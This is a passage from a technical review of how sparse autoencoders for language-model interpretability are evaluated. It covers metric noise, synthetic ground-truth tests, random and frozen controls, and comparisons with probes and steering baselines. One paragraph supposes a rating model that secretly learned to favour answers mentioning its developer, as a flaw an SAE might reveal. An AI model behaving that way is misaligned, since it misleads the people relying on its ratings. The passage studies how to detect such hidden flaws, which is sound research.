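|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.03 |
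| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.04 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.06 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest difference that a researcher can establish by scoring two SAEs once each. (The figures with two decimals apply Chanin's formula to his standard deviations.) If each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With s known exactly, the usual 95% cut-off would be 1.96 times this. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin uses the t-distribution, which raises the multiplier to 2.78:

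smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

For TPP at 50 latents, the scores of two SAEs, each run once, must differ by more than 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083 to show that the SAEs differ. That gap is almost as large as the average score. Scores of 0.10 and 0.17, for example, would be too close to show a difference.

Averaging several runs of the test lowers the threshold. Chanin gives 1.6 × s for three runs per SAE and 1.0 × s for five, but his formula gives about 2.3 × s and 1.5 × s. Three runs would therefore lower the TPP threshold to about 0.05, and five runs to about 0.03.

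The percentages make TPP look worse than it is at small numbers of latents. Its standard deviation is 0.010 at both 10 and 500 latents, which is 39% of the average score at 10 latents but only 2.8% at 500. The noise also depends on the SAE. At 50 latents, TPP varied by 18% on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, 7.3% on one for GPT-2 small and 5.7% on one for Llama-3.1-8B. Chanin advises researchers to measure the noise on their own SAEs if they need a careful threshold.

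RAVEL's two parts, Cause and Isolation, had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average, the combined RAVEL score, had a standard deviation of only 0.001. This can only happen if runs with a higher Cause had a lower Isolation by almost the same amount. The combined score is therefore repeatable, but a small difference in Cause or Isolation alone is not.

### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

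Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an average of 50 or 100 active latents, and he scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all improved as training went on. SCR and TPP often got worse. The table shows the change in score per billion training tokens for the two SAEs with 50 active latents:

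| Test and SAE | 10 latents ablated | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| SCR, BatchTopK | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

Chanin writes in his overview that TPP gets worse as an SAE trains, but this holds for all four SAEs only at 50 latents or more. At 10 latents, the setting he calls canonical, TPP rose for all four, while SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

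A falling score suggests that a test may be faulty, but doesn't prove it. The sparsity objective encourages feature absorption, so an SAE could in principle reconstruct better as it trains while spreading a concept over more latents. In that case, SCR should fall. Karvonen and colleagues had also scored SAEs during training and found that many metrics came close to their final values by 50 million tokens, then improved slowly. They used TopK and ReLU SAEs and stopped at 500 million tokens, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

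### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers often want to compare small changes to one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many group sizes training drew at each step. He trained each version from three seeds and scored it at several checkpoints, then split each metric's variance into variance between versions, between seeds and between checkpoints of the same run.

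For sae-probes with one latent, the version accounted for 27% of the total, the seed for 8% and the checkpoint for 65%. For SCR at 20 latents, the version accounted for 15%, the seed for 68% and the checkpoint for 17%. If a researcher had trained each version once, the SCR ranking would have depended mostly on which seeds they used.

In a simulation with pure noise, the version's share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 20% for only 7 of the 34 metrics: four basic measures (MSE, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of latents that ever fire), sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. The metrics' rankings of the versions were also almost independent, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs in the longer training runs. The rankings from sparse probing with one latent and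 with ten even tended to disagree.

This is a severe test because the four versions may be about equally good, in which case even a perfect metric would show little difference between them. The checkpoint share also includes real improvement during training, which makes some good metrics look noisier. Still, the results show that a single training run is a poor basis for choosing between such versions. Chanin trained all these SAEs on the same layer of one language model, so the proportions may differ for other layers or models.

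### Testing the tests on known features

A score can be repeatable and still reward the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin needed data with known features, which he took from a benchmark he had helped to build. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions:

x = Σ cᵢ dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive) and b is a fixed offset. About 34 features are active at a time. Some features are active often and others very rarely. Most belong to trees of related features, much as "golden retriever" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at once. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, because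 the same is probably true of real SAEs.

The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the total similarity between their directions, then averages the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. If two latents match their features with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the MCC is 0.7. The F1 score measures whether a latent fires when its best-matching feature is active.

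No design recovered the features perfectly, even though the data have exactly the structure that SAEs assume. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 of up to 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time by how well each explains what remains of the activation, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better and recovered the features less well. Reconstruction error can therefore favour the wrong SAEs, even if it is precise.

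For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels. He also made a perfect SAE by giving it the directions and exact activations of the first 4,096 features. The synthetic version of sparse probing asks whether a certain feature, or a combination of features, is active. TPP uses groups of four sibling features, and SCR uses pairs from different trees. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and the MCC of the 35 trained SAEs:

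| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth at every setting but did not distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents and single features, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These synthetic tasks support the idea behind sae-probes, but they can't test whether its 113 real datasets are well chosen.

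No setting of TPP did well on both checks. At 10 latents, TPP had no relationship with MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with F1, so SAEs whose latents fired at the right times tended to score lower. At 500 latents, it agreed better with MCC, but its score fell during training on real activations.

SCR at 10 latents agreed with MCC about as well as sparse probing did. However, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones at that setting, and with 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to score lower. One likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature. Removing hundreds more takes away information that the classifier needs, while an SAE that spreads the feature over many latents may benefit from the extra removals.

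Chanin also tried three variations of the synthetic data, changing how often features were active or how much their strengths varied. The rank correlation between SCR at 10 latents and MCC was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. He regards this spread as a serious sign of unreliability, but chance could explain much of it. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 if the two scores are unrelated. The perfect SAE's low rank and the reversal at larger settings are stronger evidence against SCR.

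### What a scrambled decoder reveals

Another of Chanin's controls shows a weakness in the tests he recommends. He shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE. Each latent still fired on the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction, so the SAE could no longer represent the model's activations properly.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
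| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, so they can't detect the damage, but SCR and TPP can. A researcher who drops SCR and TPP still needs a test that depends on the decoder, and RAVEL is the only other one among the six. RAVEL couldn't be part of the synthetic check because it needs a language model that knows facts about real entities. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B, so researchers who study other models have no ready replacement for SCR and TPP.

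### The case for Matryoshka SAEs

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three of SAEBench's remaining six metrics: absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

Matryoshka's SCR result is weak evidence in its favour, and its TPP result is weaker still. SAEBench's main results use 20 latents, while Chanin treats 10 as canonical. In a smaller synthetic comparison, he found that SCR still agreed with MCC at 20 latents, and the reversal appeared only at 50. Noise between runs also can't easily explain a lead of 30% to 40%. If that lead is relative, 30% of an SCR score of 0.263 is about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.03. TPP, however, was noisy at 20 latents and unrelated to MCC at 10.

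Training length may matter too. At 20 latents, the gap in SCR between the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with 50 active latents grew by about 0.07 per billion training tokens, mainly because the BatchTopK score fell. BatchTopK SAEs may get worse at separating concepts as they train, or SCR may wrongly penalise them, and SCR scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

Of the other three metrics, sparse probing showed only a small and doubtful lead to begin with. The RAVEL result is stronger, because the audit found that RAVEL's combined score is repeatable and can separate similar SAEs. Chanin didn't audit absorption, which he considers a test for one defect rather than a measure of general quality.

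SynthSAEBench provides further evidence for Matryoshka SAEs that doesn't depend on SCR or TPP. Their advantage in recovering features persisted under most changes to the data, including a deeper hierarchy, though ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied greatly. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built hierarchy into the data, and Matryoshka SAEs are designed for hierarchy, so the advantage could be smaller in a language model whose features are less hierarchical. The evidence supports using Matryoshka SAEs to reduce absorption and recover general concepts, but it is weaker for the claim that they separate concepts better overall.

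### A method judged partly by these scores

Sarawatula and Klindt used SAEBench to argue for whitening activations before SAE training. Their headline gains are 7.3% on sparse probing, 54% on SCR and 372% on TPP. The first figure comes from TopK SAEs and the other two from ReLU SAEs. The full results, averaged over two language models, two dictionary sizes and several sparsity levels, are less uniform:

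| Test | ReLU | ReLU with whitening | TopK | TopK with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The 372% gain is so large because the original TPP score was close to zero. Even with whitening, ReLU SAEs scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on both SCR and TPP, and whitening did not significantly change either score for TopK SAEs.

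The gains for ReLU SAEs are statistically significant, but their cause is less certain. Whitening changes the scale of the activations, so the same sparsity penalty may produce a different L0, and TPP tends to rise with L0. The averages also include SAEs for Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues consider too weak for these tests.

The improvement in sparse probing is more convincing. It appears in both designs, including TopK, where the number of active latents is fixed, and sparse probing did reasonably well in the audit. The improvement shows that single latents became better detectors of the labelled concepts. It can't show that changing those latents would have the right effect on the model, as the scrambled decoder demonstrates. Running sae-probes and RAVEL on the Gemma SAEs would test both how well the latents detect concepts and what changing them does.

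SCR and TPP are still in use. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, includes both in its SAEBench evaluation. Such results would be easier to interpret if papers reported scores for several numbers of latents and several training seeds.

### Whether another training run finds the same features

An SAE's latents may not appear again in another SAE, even if its score is repeatable. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in one SAE may therefore not find it after training a new one, even if both SAEs have nearly the same benchmark scores.

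Song and colleagues have proposed measuring this directly with a consistency score called the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It works like the MCC in SynthSAEBench, but pairs the latents of two SAEs with each other instead of with known features. It requires no labels, so researchers can use it on any language model, but they have to train at least two SAEs.

Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean the latents are wrong. In SynthSAEBench, an SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. If two SAEs each recovered a random 4,096 of those features perfectly, only about 25% of the features recovered by one would also be recovered by the other. Real SAEs tend to learn common features first, so the overlap should be higher, but some disagreement is natural when there are more features than latents.

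High consistency doesn't guarantee correct latents either. If training always causes the latent for "short" to absorb "starts with S", every run will contain the same flawed latent and the SAEs will match well. Researchers can use a consistency score to find latents that depend on the training seed, but they still need to test what a latent represents.

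## Baselines that a sparse autoencoder should beat

An SAE can get repeatable scores and still do no better than a much simpler method. Researchers use baselines to check two things. Controls, such as an SAE with random directions, show whether the SAE learned anything from training. Alternative tools, such as an ordinary probe on the model's activations, show whether the SAE is the best way to do a particular job. An SAE could pass the first check and fail the second if it recovered many real features but detected spam less accurately than a probe trained to do so.

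### Neurons and principal components

The baselines that need the least compute require no SAE training. A tester can score each MLP neuron, each entry of the activation vector or each principal component as if it were an SAE latent. Karvonen and colleagues fitted their PCA baseline on 200 million activations. Gemma Scope SAEs clearly beat all three baselines on automated interpretability. On sparse probing, SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially when the probe used five latents instead of one.

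These baselines are easy to beat partly because they offer fewer candidates than an SAE. A tester looking for a detector of French text in Gemma-2-2B can choose the best of 2,304 activation entries, or the best of 65,000 latents in a large SAE. Even if the detectors were random, the best of 65,000 would usually do better than the best of 2,304, so a fair control needs as many latents as the SAE.

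### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built controls of this size by fixing one part of an SAE at its random starting values and training the rest as usual:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, and the SAE learns when each latent should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
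- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide what activates each latent stay random, and the SAE learns the directions and the activation thresholds.

The paper reports that these controls roughly match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These figures use the best control for each score, and no single control did well on everything. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

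| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

For sparse probing and automated interpretability, a frozen encoder is a better control than a frozen decoder. Neither score uses the decoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still train the part they measure. The frozen encoder did much worse. Its single-latent accuracy of 0.638 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single activation entries at the same layer. With five latents, its accuracy was 0.12 below the trained SAE's. On automated interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5, only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged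 0.90.

RAVEL does depend on the decoder, and the frozen decoder scored only 0.554 on it, compared with about 0.5 for changing nothing. Random directions were therefore of little use for changing facts. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE, but its directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a real feature is usually nearly perpendicular to the starting point, and a soft-frozen latent can move a long way towards it.

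Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any random starting direction. That is correct, but a latent may be useful with much weaker alignment. They also tried a stricter limit, which kept each latent's direction within a similarity of 0.95 of its starting direction. At that limit, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature perpendicular to its start. The RAVEL score fell to 0.681 and the single-latent probing score to 0.637. The RAVEL result supports their argument better than the 0.8 version does, because most of the score remained even though the directions could move much less.

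RAVEL is uninformative at the other two layers tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so the controls had little room to score lower.

The paper's significance tests also show more differences than its headline suggests. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues say that about a quarter of the probing and RAVEL comparisons showed no significant gap, but 19 of 60 is nearly a third. With only three seeds per SAE, the tests may have missed real differences in some of these 19.

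On automated interpretability, the BatchTopK SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, almost the same as the trained SAE, though this comes from one run with 200 latents per SAE. A high score therefore gives little assurance that the latents' directions match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs as an approach.

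They also tested whether trained SAEs recover known features, using synthetic activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and SAEs with 3,200 latents. About 20 features were active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them very common.

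When Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four designs on data from SynthSAEBench, TopK also recovered features best, and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka did best on that benchmark, but Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic test and measured recovery slightly differently, so the ranking may depend on the training settings. This weakens the synthetic evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. TopK's success didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one.

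### SAEs trained on an untrained model

Another control trains the SAE in the same way, but on a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned no concepts, so any structure the SAE finds must come from the text or the network's architecture.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs for the trained models with SAEs for three random versions:

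- the model's actual weights before any training, known as step 0;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, including the token embeddings;
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. They scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. On smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low.

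The noise control suggests an explanation for the high scores. In a random model, a given word still has the same embedding each time, so the activations carry information about the input word. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single word. For example, Heap and colleagues found a latent for "papers" and another for "trainers" in the step-0 model. Such latents are easy to describe and score, although the model has learned nothing about either word. The noise control removes this regularity, and the scores are no longer high.

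To check whether the latents differed in other ways, the team measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. The entropy of this distribution is zero if a latent fires only on "papers" and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight different words. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. It stayed lower in the random models. Some latents in the trained Pythia-6.9B had both high entropy and good descriptions, but none in the random versions did.

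High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because latents in the noise control also had high entropy and were impossible to describe. Together, the two measures distinguish trained models from random ones better than automated interpretability alone.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found larger differences. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using the trained model and its step 0 checkpoint. The trained model's SAEs were clearly better on sparse probing, SCR and a reconstruction score based on KL divergence, and slightly better on automated interpretability. They scored lower on TPP, but TPP scores can't be compared between language models.

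The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On automated interpretability, both found little or no gap at this model size. The large differences came from sparse probing and SCR, which Heap and colleagues didn't use. Karvonen and colleagues, who used detection instead of fuzzing, suggest that the scoring method may also matter. In fuzzing, the judge sees a word such as "papers" already marked, which makes the task easy. But Heap and colleagues also tried detection and again found similar scores for trained and random models, so the scoring method probably explains little.

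The choice of random model may matter more. Heap and colleagues found that the model at step 0 of training resembled the trained model less than versions with matched random weights did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. Karvonen and colleagues used only step 0, so their control may have been easier to beat.

Part of the gap in sparse probing also comes from the language model rather than the SAE. An ordinary probe on all the activations was 94% accurate on the trained Pythia-1B and 84% accurate on the random one, so the random model's SAE had less information to extract. The comparison should therefore include an ordinary probe on each model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. They found that the random model's SAEs performed about as well as, or worse than, reading the activations directly.

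Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random models. One found that automated interpretability could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. Another found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suggest that chess differs because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, don't necessarily correspond to rare tokens. A score therefore has to measure more than word recognition to separate trained language models from random ones.

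### Probes trained directly on activations

An SAE that passes these controls may still be worse than existing tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their main results use Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope.

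The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, with ten settings for each. They all used the model's activation on the last token of each text. The SAE probes used sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents.

With so many SAEs to choose from, a researcher could easily find one that beats the baselines on the test data by chance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best AUC on validation data, as a practitioner might. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added, then compared the test AUCs of the chosen methods.

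With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because validation scores don't perfectly predict test scores. For example, if an SAE probe has a higher validation AUC than logistic regression (0.92 versus 0.90) but a lower test AUC (0.89 versus 0.91), the practitioner picks the SAE probe and ends up with a test AUC 0.02 lower.

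This may be an unfair setting for SAEs. An ordinary probe can use everything in the activation, while an SAE probe can use only what the chosen latents capture. SAEs should help most when the data are poor, because a probe limited to meaningful latents has fewer ways to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
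|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression on average |
| Changed test data | Eight tasks with, for example, another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

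In each of the first two conditions, the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, so the procedure did test them. With wrong labels or changed test data, the validation set would have been misleading, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The latents' descriptions did help improve some SAE probes. On three of the tasks with changed test data, the team had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", one latent responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects from scientific experiments. Using only the top-ranked latent raised AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. An ordinary probe is harder to edit this way. But the SAE probes were behind ordinary probes to begin with, and the gains come from only two tasks.

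*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post on the same work, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but their advantage disappeared when the team found a stronger baseline. This makes it hard to trust a positive result when researchers tuned the SAE carefully but not the baseline.

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether probes that detect harmful intent in users' prompts still worked on prompts unlike those in training. SAEs underperformed ordinary linear probes, which were very accurate and took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. The evidence behind that decision concerns a known concept for which labelled examples were available.

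### Steering without an SAE

Prompting and fine-tuning are simple baselines for steering. A user who wants a model to write about the sea can ask it to, and a developer with examples of such writing can train the model on them. Adding an SAE latent to the activations is worthwhile only if it does something better or more efficiently than these methods.

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing SAEs with simple baselines. Its main finding is that simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. Its materials include instructions for a language model to write an ordinary response to a request, and one that relates to a chosen concept even if the result isn't fully coherent.

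In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal, arguing that the earlier result was unfair to SAEs because of how latents were selected and labelled. With their supervised procedure for both steps, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that an SAE can contain good steering directions that a poor selection method misses. Better selection similarly improved SAE-based unlearning.

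The rebuttal is also partial because supervised selection requires labelled examples of the concept, and a developer who has those can also use LoRA. Nearly matching LoRA is therefore not enough to justify training an SAE, although a developer who already has one could reuse it for many concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that latents chosen only by the interpretability-based parts of their procedure had surprisingly strong effects that matched the latents' labels. This result is more encouraging for SAEs, because someone browsing a dictionary of latents would rely on clear labels.

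They found that a low L0 may not be crucial for this kind of steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues had found a clear link between interpretability and steering only in sparser SAEs. How researchers choose latents could explain the difference, so a steering comparison should test several selection methods and several levels of sparsity.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. Suppose a model that rates answers has learned to favour those that mention its developer. A probe could detect this easily, but nobody would train one without already suspecting the problem. An SAE gives researchers a list of latents to read, and an unexpected latent might reveal the problem. An SAE that loses to probes on known concepts may therefore still be useful for discovering unknown ones.

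The evidence for this is still thin. Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier successes, but caution that each study covers a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour. In the first study, researchers used SHIFT to find and remove a bias in a classifier. In the second, SAEs revealed undesirable features that a preference model had learned. In the third, ablating latents was better than baselines at stopping a model from producing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. The third study also concerns a behaviour the researchers had already chosen, so it provides little evidence about discovery.

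In their own study, which includes tasks closer to discovery, SAE latents seemed useful for spotting accidental patterns in datasets and for finding poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. This is evidence against SAEs having a special advantage on those tasks, though the tasks don't test for concepts inside a model that leave no obvious trace in a dataset.

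In a fairer test of discovery, researchers would plant several flaws in a model and ask people who haven't been told what they are to find them. One group would use an SAE, and another would spend the same time reading the model's outputs, perhaps with help from a language model. The score would be the number of flaws found, minus a penalty for false alarms. A random control would also be useful, because latents from an untrained model can have convincing descriptions that could easily mislead investigators.

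### What to report with a new SAE

No single baseline is enough, because each rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Baseline | Why a paper needs it |
|---|---|
| Neurons, activation entries and principal components | To show that the SAE improves on units available without training one |
| Frozen encoder | To show that learned activation patterns matter for probing and automated interpretability |
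| Frozen and soft-frozen decoders | To show that learned directions matter for reconstruction and RAVEL |
| SAE on a model with matched random weights | To show that the latents reflect something the model learned, not just which words are in the text |
| Established SAE design with the same data, dictionary size and L0 | To show that the new design caused the improvement |
| Tuned probe on the full activations | To show whether the SAE is useful for detecting a known concept |
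| Prompting and fine-tuning | To show whether the SAE is useful for steering |

A paper needs the last two only if it claims the SAE is useful for those tasks. The controls matter for any claim that the SAE has found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen versions with the same data and settings as the new SAE, and scoring them on every metric the paper uses to support that claim. They also recommend using several seeds where possible, and looking at the gap on each metric instead of giving one overall verdict.

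A trained SAE's score is much easier to interpret alongside both a control and a skyline. On RAVEL, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.720, the frozen decoder 0.554 and Karvonen and colleagues' supervised skyline 0.87. The trained SAE covered about half the distance from the frozen decoder's random directions to the skyline.

Most teams that can train an SAE can also run these controls. Each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so the three frozen versions would add about 36 hours for one seed, or 108 hours for three seeds. A team with less computing time could run the controls at one typical L0 and test the full range of sparsity levels only in the comparison with established designs.
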